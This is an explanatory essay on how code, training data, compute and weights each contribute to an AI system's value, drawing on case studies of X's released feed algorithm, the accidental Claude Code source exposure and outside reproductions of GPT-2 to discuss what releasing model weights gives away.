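# Code, training data and weights: where the value of an AI system lies, and what that means for releasing model weights

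## What an AI system is made of, and why its code is the short part

A modern AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, combines ordinary software with a neural network. Programmers write the software, but they write only an outline of the network, usually a few hundred lines of code. An automatic process called training fills in the rest as billions of numbers called weights. Training requires very large collections of text or images and a great deal of computing power, both of which cost far more than writing the outline.

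A developer can publish some of these parts and keep the others. Size alone cannot establish which of these choices matters most, though many people reason from it. They argue that publishing the code gives little away because the code is tiny, and that the important decision is whether to release the weights, which are huge and expensive. This conclusion may well be right in most cases, but it is not always clear what "gives little away" means.

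### The parts, and how training makes weights out of data

The architecture code is the program that defines a network's structure and how it turns an input into an output. Most leading general-purpose models share one structure, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A transformer for text takes in a sequence of tokens (short words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer multiplies its input by large grids of numbers, called weights or parameters, and combines the results. The architecture code sets how many weights there are and where they sit in the network, but not their values.

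Before training the values are random and the output is gibberish. The training code, a second program, changes that. It takes a stretch of text from the training data, runs it through the network and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that in fact comes next. The measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A confident correct guess therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and the training code moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

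new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real training programs use refinements of this rule. The program repeats the process on one stretch of text after another until it has used trillions of tokens. No person chooses the value of a weight. Grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning end up in the weights because they help predict text.

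This first stage is pre-training. For the largest models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by training the model on chosen examples, or by rewarding it for good answers and penalising it for bad ones.

Two more ingredients, compute and training methods, are easy to overlook because neither is a downloadable file. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in operations or chip-hours. Training methods are the know-how of a training run: which data to mix in what proportions, how fast the model should learn, in what order to run the stages, and how to save computation. Some of this know-how is in the training code, some is in papers, and some is known only to the staff.

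More software surrounds the finished model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and filters. Software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can work through a task of many steps is an agent harness, which they call scaffolding. A harness can be very long, but it is conventional code written by programmers, and none of it is trained.

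### Training as compilation

In ordinary programming, people write source code they can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file that a machine can run but people can hardly read. *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies this scheme to neural networks, and the analogy is still in use. The source code is the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, together with the architecture, which supplies a rough skeleton. Training corresponds to compilation, and the trained network, with its weights filled in, is the binary.

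Most of the programming is therefore work on data. Karpathy wrote that if a network fails on some rare kind of case, the remedy is to add labelled examples of that case, not to edit the code. Architectures and training systems, meanwhile, were becoming "increasingly standardized into a commodity". Some details of the essay are dated. Its typical network has millions of weights and learns from labelled examples, while a present-day language model has billions and learns mostly from plain text. Even so, someone who publishes only a model's architecture code has not published its source code in the way one publishes a web browser's, because the dataset, which is the larger part of the source, is missing.

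Training a model costs far more than compiling a program, which limits the comparison between them. Anyone can download a browser's source code and compile it on a home computer to get the same browser. Someone who downloads a model's dataset and architecture must still pay for all the training, and will end up with different weights that, with luck, give the model similar ability. Building a similar model this way, without the original weights, is called reproduction.

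The comparison of weights to a compiled binary also fails because weights are easier to change, and this difference matters more for release. Changing an ordinary program without its source code is slow and difficult, which is why free software campaigners have always insisted on access to the source. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune them, which means running the training procedure again from the existing values on a small amount of new data, without needing the original dataset. Developers fine-tune released weights to handle minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and Bengio and colleagues point out that people with worse intentions can use the same technique to undo a developer's safety training. The recipient of weights can therefore do much of what, with ordinary software, only the holder of the source could do.

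Ordinary software also has no good counterpart to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student's developer needs only those answers. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, since it needs a teacher, but it can transfer ability from a model whose weights have stayed private.

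### One example in numbers

The following example shows the proportions of code, training data and weights for a hypothetical text model with 7 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion tokens.

| Part | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | about 20 kilobytes | 500 lines of some 40 characters |
| Weights | 14 gigabytes | 7 billion × 2 bytes |
| Training text | about 20 terabytes | 5 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes |
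| Compute | 2.1 × 10^23 operations | 6 × 7 billion × 5 trillion |
| Chip time | about 146,000 chip-hours | at 4 × 10^14 operations a second |

The factor of 6 is a common rule of thumb. When the network makes a prediction, it performs about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation adds about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight per token. The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Chips in a real run fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At the assumed speed, one chip would need more than 16 years to train the model, and a thousand would need about six days.

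In this example the weights take up 700,000 times as much space as the code, and the training text takes up a billion times as much as the code. There are nearly 3,000 bytes of text for every weight, and each weight takes up only two bytes, so the weights cannot be a copy of the training data. They hold patterns drawn from it, along with some passages that the model has memorised. A developer who releases the weights therefore does not release the training data.

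The chip time for the run would cost roughly half a million dollars. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) puts the median posted price of an H100 in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity, which makes the total about $570,000 or $475,000. Customers probably pay less than posted prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that mid-October transaction price with an advertised median of $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, the run would cost about $400,000.

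The cost of replacing these weights changes with the price of GPU time, however. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. At those prices, the same run would have cost about $965,000 in 2023 and about $410,000 in 2026, a drop of more than half for the same weights.

The figure also covers only a single training run that succeeds the first time. It leaves out failed runs, the smaller experiments a team uses to choose its data mixture and learning rate, collecting and cleaning 20 terabytes of text, post-training, and the salaries of everyone involved. Some of these can cost more than renting the hardware. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though such a system is also much larger than the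 one in the example.

Someone who receives the weights can skip the 146,000 chip-hours of training that someone with only the 20 kilobytes of code would still need. The weights are a modest download of 14 gigabytes. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, a good-sized shelf of books, takes 6 × 7 billion × 10 million operations, which is about 18 minutes of chip time and costs little more than a dollar. Preparing the new data and checking the result will cost more than that.

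### The argument in premises

With these figures in hand, the case for treating code as the unimportant part can be set out as follows:

1. The code that defines a modern AI model is short.
2. The main ideas in that code are already public.
3. What a model can do comes from its training data and compute, and training stores the result in the weights.
4. Therefore, publishing the code reveals little.

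Those who accept the argument usually add a corollary: a developer's real decision is whether to release the weights.

Much of the direct evidence for the first premise comes from Karpathy, who has spent years writing ever smaller versions of GPT, the family of transformers that OpenAI began. According to its description, *minGPT* implements the whole model in about 300 lines, and GPT "is not a complicated model". Its successor, *nanoGPT*, has about 300 lines of architecture code and about 300 more for the training loop. The last version is a single file of 200 lines. Karpathy claims in *microgpt* that this file contains the full algorithmic content of training and running such a model, and that "everything else is just efficiency". The file includes dataset handling, the splitting of text into tokens, backpropagation, the architecture, the training loop and the generation of new text.

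Efficiency takes a lot of code, though. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a small but complete imitation of ChatGPT that includes code to train the model, code to run it and a web page for talking to it. The project is around 8,000 lines long, forty times the length of *microgpt*, and is meant to run on a single machine with eight chips. A company that trains on tens of thousands of chips also needs software to divide the work among them, keep them busy and recover when some fail, and the agent harness adds more code. So the first premise is true of architecture code but not of all the code a developer owns, and the word "code" in the argument can shift from one meaning to the other unnoticed.

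Much the same is true of the second premise. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and the basic design of a GPT is now so widely known that one person can rewrite one from scratch as a teaching exercise. Outsiders know far less about how the best current models are trained. Bengio and colleagues say that public knowledge of how developers build the most advanced models is limited, and they accept that some of the secrecy protects trade secrets. If so, the developers at least believe they know something their rivals do not.

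The argument depends most on the third premise. Karpathy's small programs can test it because they run essentially the same algorithm as far larger models. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), the 200-line program has 4,192 weights and trains on 32,000 names, after which it can only make up more names. Given about four days on eight chips and a large collection of web text, *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million weights and writes passable sentences. Four hours of training with *nanochat*, for about $100, produce a model that can just about hold a conversation, and twelve hours with the same code produce a better one. Without scale, the algorithm clearly produces very little ability.

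But these comparisons show only that data and compute are necessary, not that nothing else counts. Showing that would require holding data and compute fixed, varying the training methods and finding no difference, and the evidence suggests that the methods do matter. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. Post-training techniques are training methods, and they may well take the form of code, though not necessarily very much of it.

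The argument is therefore sound if "the code" means the architecture code of a standard transformer, since all three premises then hold well enough. The conclusion does not follow for whatever code a developer has, because the first two premises are then doubtful and the third is incomplete. Whether the argument applies in a given case depends on what that code contains.

### Four meanings of "value"

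Even on the narrow reading, the conclusion is ambiguous. Calling part of an AI system valuable, or saying that publishing it gives something away, can mean at least four things.

We can compare the parts of an AI system in several ways. One is length, the number of lines or bytes a part takes up. Another is replacement cost, the amount an outsider would have to spend to get something equally good without the part. A third is how much an informed person would learn from studying it. A fourth is commercial advantage, the profit the owner would lose if competitors had the part.

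A file's length doesn't determine how hard it is to replace, what can be learned from it or what a customer would pay for it. Before training, the weights of the 7-billion-weight model in the example are random, yet they fill a 14-gigabyte file, exactly as long as the file of trained weights. Any computer can produce a replacement for the random file in minutes, nobody can learn anything from it and no customer would pay for it. The trained file differs because half a million dollars' worth of computation has shaped its weights.

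The parts of an AI system that cost the most to replace are also not necessarily the ones that teach a reader the most. The trained weights are expensive, but a person who opens the file sees 7 billion numbers. Karpathy acknowledged this in *Software 2.0*: the networks work well, "but it's very hard to tell how". Researchers do learn from weights by running them and experimenting on them, but this is slow work. A competent programmer could replace the 20 kilobytes of architecture code in perhaps a few days, yet a student who reads the code carefully will understand how a language model computes its output. The student's professor may learn nothing from it, because how much a publication reveals depends on what its readers already know. The second premise, that the ideas are already public, therefore supports the conclusion more than the first does.

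The size of training data is also a poor guide to how hard it is to get. The 20 terabytes of text are by far the largest item in the example, but if they come from public web pages, others can collect something similar. A few thousand worked solutions by specialists would fit on a memory stick and might be harder to get.

Commercial advantage depends on what competitors have, which is not recorded in the files. If another developer released a better model of the same size for free, the weights in the example would still cost half a million dollars to train again, but they would no longer earn their owner anything. Conversely, a few lines of code can be very valuable if they make a very large training run much cheaper and nobody else has thought of them. DeepSeek's published methods provide a practical test of this objection.

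Publishing standard architecture code gives away little of financial or competitive value, though how much it teaches depends on the reader. Publishing a previously unpublished training method could give away a lot in all three respects, even if the code is short.

### What "open" covers

The word "open" can apply to one part of an AI system and not another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whatever else its developer withholds. Open-source AI must also include the code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. People disagree about exactly which components and terms the label requires. Journalists and companies often use "open source" for open-weight models too.

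Bengio and colleagues describe access to AI models on a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released in full. The table below follows their scale but merges access through an app with access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model.

| Release option | Weights | Code | Training data | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | no | no | no | none |
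| Access through an app or API | no | no | no | requests to a model that the provider runs |
| API access to fine-tuning | no | no | no | requests, plus fine-tuning through the provider |
| Open-weight | yes | often only the code to run the model | not required | as the licence allows |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | yes | yes | yes | broad, with some limits |
| Fully open (open-source) | yes | yes | yes | any |

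The scale's examples of the open-weight step are Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, is one step more open because its developers also published data and code, but they attached limits on use. The scale covers only models, so it leaves out the agent harness. A company can release either the harness or the weights and keep the other private.

The steps also differ in what a developer can take back. A provider that runs its own model can watch for misuse, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model entirely. Bengio and colleagues stress that weights cannot be recalled once they are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep running it, fine-tuning it and passing it on. Withholding the weights is not complete protection either, because others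 can use the answers a closed model gives its customers to train a student model.

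## Code made public without the model: X's feed algorithm and Claude Code

In two recent cases, outsiders got most of the code of a working AI product but not the model it depends on. Twitter, now X, has published the code behind its feed several times since March 2023. Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. Both programs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so if publishing their code gives little away, the reason can't be that AI code is short.

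### What Twitter published in 2023

The "For You" feed picks a few dozen posts for each user out of millions. The program first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A trained model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability P by a fixed number and adds up the results:

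score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × P(repost) + …

Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts that break the rules, and the remaining posts appear in the feed from highest score to lowest. X's engineers call the multipliers a, b and c "weights", but "coefficients" is a safer name because they are a few dozen settings chosen by people. The learned weights are inside the model that produces the probabilities.

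When Twitter released the code on 31 March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that it should let anyone interested "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reproduces his post.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed Twitter's release in 2023 for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind that most large platforms use. Twitter had published code for training the ranking models, but not the trained models or the records of user behaviour they had learned from, because releasing those would have violated users' privacy. Twitter suggested training on simulated data instead, which is a good exercise for an engineer who wants to learn how to build a recommender but does not let anyone work out why Twitter showed a certain post to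 a certain person. Narayanan added that data matter much more than code in such systems, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

Narayanan found the list of coefficients most informative. Twitter changes these numbers often and stores them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. Bekavac and Mayer report that the published coefficient for a reply was 27 times that for a like, and that the coefficient for a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author was 150 times that for a like. Narayanan could also see that Twitter gave no credit for predicted dwell time, the time a user spends looking at a post, and that it heavily penalised posts if the user seemed likely to click "not interested". He thought platforms should routinely publish this kind of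 information, whether or not they publish the code.

The code itself did reveal one important fact, that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. But the multipliers don't show how many more people saw those posts, because a higher score may help a post just below the cut-off a great deal and does nothing for one already at the top of a feed.

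The political scientist Solomon Messing, writing for NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, was similarly sceptical. He argued that outsiders would need the features, parameters and data as well as the code, and that even then they would probably have to test the running system, because it behaves differently for each user. Twitter had just raised the price of bulk access to its data to about $500,000 a year, so most researchers could not afford such tests.

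### What the later releases added

X updated the 2023 repository in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a second repository for a rewritten system, which it has since substantially extended twice.

| Release | Main contents | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | feed code, code to train the ranking models, coefficients (published separately) | trained models, user data, most code for training safety classifiers |
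| September 2025 | updated feed code, including its links to Grok | trained models, live settings, Grok's prompts |
| January 2026 | rewritten feed code, example code for the new ranking model | trained model, training data, coefficients |
| May 2026 | a small trained model and code to run it, advertising code, content classifiers | full-size model, training data, coefficients |
| August 2026 | live coefficients, visibility filters, production training code, synthetic data | full-size model, real user data, some classifier prompts |

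Bekavac and Mayer's audit of the September 2025 version of X's feed algorithm is the most thorough study of any of these releases. The repository held about 615,000 lines of code. The auditors started where the program assembles a user's feed and worked backwards, tracing each decision to the code and data behind it until they reached the source or ran out of published material. They sorted what they found by how much an outsider could inspect: logic with its settings, logic without its settings, a call to an unpublished service, or only a name.

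One of the posts they traced was a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for someone who doesn't follow the author. An outsider can fully check the rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old, but the next steps are harder to check. An unpublished model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the program combines the predictions using coefficients. The published code sets these coefficients to zero, and the real values come from elsewhere. The program then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of it. But X can override both multipliers, so someone reading the code knows that there is a reduction but not how large it is.

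The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish. It also found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer uses, which could be mistaken for live features. The auditors could not tell which parts were switched on because they could study only what X had released.

The subscriber boost shows how a system can become harder to understand even as its owner publishes more code. In 2023 anyone could find the boost's multipliers, 4 and 2, in the published code. By 2025 X had removed them or left them in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still took into account whether a post's author subscribed, however, and could have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. Finding out whether paying for a subscription increased reach therefore required the model itself.

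According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, X's rewritten feed algorithm is built around a single transformer, whereas the sprawling 2023 code had hundreds of hand-made features. The transformer, Phoenix, borrows its architecture from Grok-1, a language model whose code Musk's company xAI had already published. Phoenix predicts a user's reactions from that user's past likes, replies, blocks and other behaviour. X (2026) described the Phoenix code in the January release as "example code". Engineers had removed the coefficients "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher who simulates social networks, told Engadget: "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model".

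Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI), argued in its *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a preference for right-wing content into the code. A model trained to predict attention, he said, will learn to favour posts that make people angry. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how such models learn, and nobody outside X could test it because X had not released the model.

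PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk had promised in January to publish updates every four weeks, but the next release in the table came four months later. It included a trained model for the first time, which X (2026) describes as a "mini" Phoenix with two transformer layers, packaged in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders could now run the whole process from retrieval to ranking without training anything themselves. This let them see how the parts fit together, but the rankings they got came from the small model.

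### What the August 2026 release settled

In July 2026 Musk pledged to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The release of 13 August was the fullest so far, but it covered only the code that affects whether and where a post appears in the For You feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it includes the code with which X trains and serves Phoenix, made-up data for experiments, and the live coefficients. These are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by a copied link and −234 for a report to the moderators.

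The coefficients multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not counts of past likes and reports. X's developers added a comment the next day to correct the many readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The developers put the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts 234 × 0.00004, or about 0.009, which is less than half as much.

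An outsider who knows every coefficient still cannot calculate the score of a real post, because the 4% and the 0.004% come from the full-size Phoenix and the viewer's history.

Where X's engineers wrote a rule by hand, on the other hand, readers can now state it exactly. One such rule keeps a prolific author from filling the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, gives the multipliers for an author's successive posts as 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and so on towards a floor of 25%. For the author's nth post this works out as

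multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

Readers could also see that X had started giving credit for dwell time. Narayanan was glad to find in 2023 that X gave it none, because people tend to stare at things they would never recommend. The August settings give each predicted second of viewing a coefficient of 0.004.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found that X had deliberately withheld the prompts for a classifier that can limit a post's visibility, and that a note in the code cited the risk of gaming. In 2023, Narayanan accepted that disclosure could help people game a feed but thought that platforms could detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. The case for secrecy seems stronger for prompts that catch spam than for the general coefficients, though secrecy leaves the people whose posts are hidden with less explanation. X has partly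 addressed this with a tool that lists the visibility-limiting labels applied to a user's posts. Social Media Today reported that X is testing the tool on a random group of accounts.

More than three years after Musk's promise, outsiders can tell which predicted reactions X rewards, and by how much, but not what X will probably show a given user. They also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. The release still has uses. Bekavac and Mayer point out that researchers who know what is missing can request those specific items under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some non-public data from very large platforms.

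Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that X published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and that parts of it run outside X. A competitor starting a new social network could therefore save a good deal of engineering work. But it would still have to train the ranking model on the behaviour of its own users, and it would have few of them at first. X could publish hundreds of thousands of lines of code and lose little, because the general design was already well known and the release did not include the trained model, which is hard to replace.

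### Claude Code: a harness without its model

Claude Code is a program that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer using Claude, a language model that runs on Anthropic's servers. The program sends Claude the task, some standing instructions and the relevant files. Claude answers with an action, such as opening another file, changing a few lines or running a test. The program checks whether the user permits the action, carries it out and sends Claude the result. This repeats until the task is finished. The agent harness does everything in this loop except generate Claude's answers.

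At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in a Claude Code update that let anyone recover about half a million lines of readable source code. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said nobody had broken in. Customers already had the program on their machines, but in a compressed form that is hard to read. A mistake of this kind couldn't have exposed the model's weights, because the program contacts the model over the internet and doesn't contain it.

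Readers could study how Anthropic's engineers had solved practical problems in running an agent: what to tell the model at the start, how to describe its tools, and what to keep when a session grows longer than the model can take in at once. They also found features that Anthropic had built but not yet launched. Knowing about such features is useful to a rival for some months, until they launch and everyone can see them.

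Claude Code's source code is similar in length to X's, but engineers wrote more of the product's behaviour by hand. X's feed depends mainly on a learned model's predictions of which posts a person will react to, and the surrounding code mostly fetches and sorts posts. Claude Code also leaves the hardest decisions to a model, but its engineers wrote many smaller decisions into the code, and a competent reader can learn from each of them.

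The model missing from Claude Code's published code is also much easier to replace than the one missing from X's. A developer who has a harness can connect it to Claude through Anthropic's paid API, to a competitor's model, or to an open-weight model on rented hardware. The result may be worse than Claude Code, but it will be a working coding agent on the first day. Nobody sells access to a model trained on the habits of X's users. Code published without its model is worth more to outsiders when they can get a substitute for the model, and good open-weight releases make substitutes easier to find.

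Legally, though, X's feed code is easier to reuse, because X gave everyone permission to do so. Anthropic published Claude Code's source by mistake, which didn't license anyone to use it, and a company that copied it into its own product would risk a copyright claim. But copyright doesn't protect the ideas behind a program, so a team that understands the design can write its own version.

### Do agents move value back into code?

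If a harness is valuable engineering, the spread of agents may weaken the claim that what matters about an AI system is in its weights. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the harness runs a test after every step and so catches and repairs half of the mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task about 60% of the time, with the same weights.

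Real tasks are more complicated than this, because some mistakes do no harm and tests don't catch a fixed share of them. But the mechanism still applies, and it matters more as tasks get longer. A harness also determines which tools the model can use and which files it receives, and a model cannot fix a bug in a file it never receives.

The same calculation also supports the opposite view. A model that makes half as many mistakes per step reaches 60% too, without any help from the harness. The next model may make elaborate checks built around a weak model unnecessary, so a harness designed for today's failures can lose its value quickly. The company that trains the models is the first to know which failures will disappear.

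In 2025 OpenAI and Google published the source code of their own command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, under the Apache 2.0 licence, but kept the weights of the leading models behind them private. This is further evidence that the value lies mainly in the model, because companies don't usually give away what they regard as their main advantage. They may have had other reasons, such as attracting developers who then pay to use the models, but in that case the revenue would still come from the model rather than the harness.

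The model and the harness are not independent. A developer can train a model on tasks in its own harness, which adapts the model to that harness's tools and instructions. A rival who copies the harness but uses another model then loses some of the benefit, as does a customer who puts the original model into a different harness. To separate their contributions, a tester would have to run several models in each of several harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget. Testing only one model in different harnesses would measure how well it works with each, and the result might not apply to other models.

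How much an accidental exposure gives away depends less on the size of the harness effect than on how hard the harness is to rebuild. Half a million lines of code took a lot of work, and a rival who can read them avoids many false starts. Still, a good team of programmers could write a comparable harness without them and test it against any model it can rent. To replace Claude, the same team would need the data, the training methods and a very large amount of compute.

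## GPT-2 and GPT-3: what it took outsiders to rebuild them

Outsiders who lack a model and cannot rent a good enough substitute can try to build one. Several groups did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI described both models in papers, but it held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and offered GPT-3 only through an API. The groups recorded what slowed them down, and their records show that missing code mattered more than the simple argument implies.

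### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The text came from 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, which was an easy way to select pages that people found worth reading. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

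Outsiders had GPT-2's architecture code from the first day, because the released code for generating text had to define the network's structure. OpenAI expected some of them to rebuild the rest. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss what such models might do.

In May OpenAI turned this into a policy of staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each of them.

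| Date (2019) | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | paper, code for generating text, model with 124 million weights |
| May | model with 355 million weights, sample outputs, a small part of the training text |
| August | model with 774 million weights |
| November | full model with 1,558 million weights |

OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). It had several reasons to do so. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's texts 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the model already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.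 It also conceded that motivated people could replicate a language model without any release. OpenAI never published the full training dataset, only about 260,000 documents, roughly 3% of the total.

### Two reproductions by students

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published one soon afterwards in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released its own. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had done the work.

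The students built a substitute dataset from OpenAI's short description. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, extracted the English text, and dropped near-duplicates and very short documents. They also removed Wikipedia, because common tests draw on it. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it cleaned its text, and the students tried and failed to get more details. Yet their model reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets, so for this purpose, knowing how OpenAI had selected its pages was nearly as good as having them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

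The students also adapted the training program of Grover, a similar model that other academics had built to study machine-written news, and found they could reuse much of its code and most of its settings. They estimated that the cloud computing was worth about $50,000, but Google had donated it. Their claim that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same is therefore somewhat overstated, since most of those parties would have needed $50,000 or a sponsor.

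An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had trained another full-size GPT-2 that spring, also on chips donated by Google. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the student's own account, puts the effort at around 200 hours, which the student thought was rather high and blamed on having to learn so much from scratch. The worst problems with Google's chips came from the code that fed them the training text. The student also spent hours searching for the cause of a crash before discovering that Google's documentation described a feature for chaining chips together that nobody had ever written. The student had to guess several of OpenAI's settings, including how the learning rate changed during the run. OpenAI's optimiser took up too much memory, so the student used a different procedure for turning the measured errors into changes to the weights. When the account was written, the student's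 version of the smallest GPT-2 was weaker than OpenAI's. The account doesn't establish why, but wrong guesses are a plausible cause.

### From $43,000 to $40

OpenAI did not disclose what the original training run cost. Using a 2019 Reddit thread and a later description of the model, Karpathy estimated about $43,000 (32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour), close to the Brown team's $50,000. He has since started a public project to match the model's performance for less.

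| Date | Machine and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 chips, 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 2.02 hours | $48 |
| Mid-March 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2024 figure comes from Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post, and is for a model the same size as the original. The later entries are for *nanochat* models, which have a different design and only have to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Willison reported the 12-hour run of October 2025, and the 1.65-hour figure comes from RepoPilot. The costs from October 2025 on assume that the whole machine rents for $24 an hour.

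In Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), the January result represents a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves roughly every nine months. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites a much lower estimate of about 75-fold since 2019, which would mean halving about every 13 months. Each result also depends partly on luck. According to Karpathy's *Leaderboard* notes, seven runs of the early March version with identical settings beat GPT-2 on average, but three of the seven models fell short.

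Better chips explain part of the long-run fall, but not the drop in training time from 12 hours to 1.65 between October 2025 and March 2026, which happened on the same machine. Changing the dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success, so the choice of text clearly mattered. Most of the remaining improvement came from the training code and its settings.

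A related public contest isolates the effect of training methods better. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed collection of text falls to a set level, and the fastest program wins. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or 31-fold. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from published papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. So most of the knowledge was already public, but it took dozens of people nearly two years to find the useful pieces and make them work together. The resulting program is short, and anyone can copy it in seconds. A developer who had it privately before the contest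 could have trained the same small model for about a thirtieth of what rivals paid.

Results on a small model may not hold for a large one, and Karpathy found that settings tuned at small scale did not always transfer. Some results do hold, though. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger models, adopted Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest.

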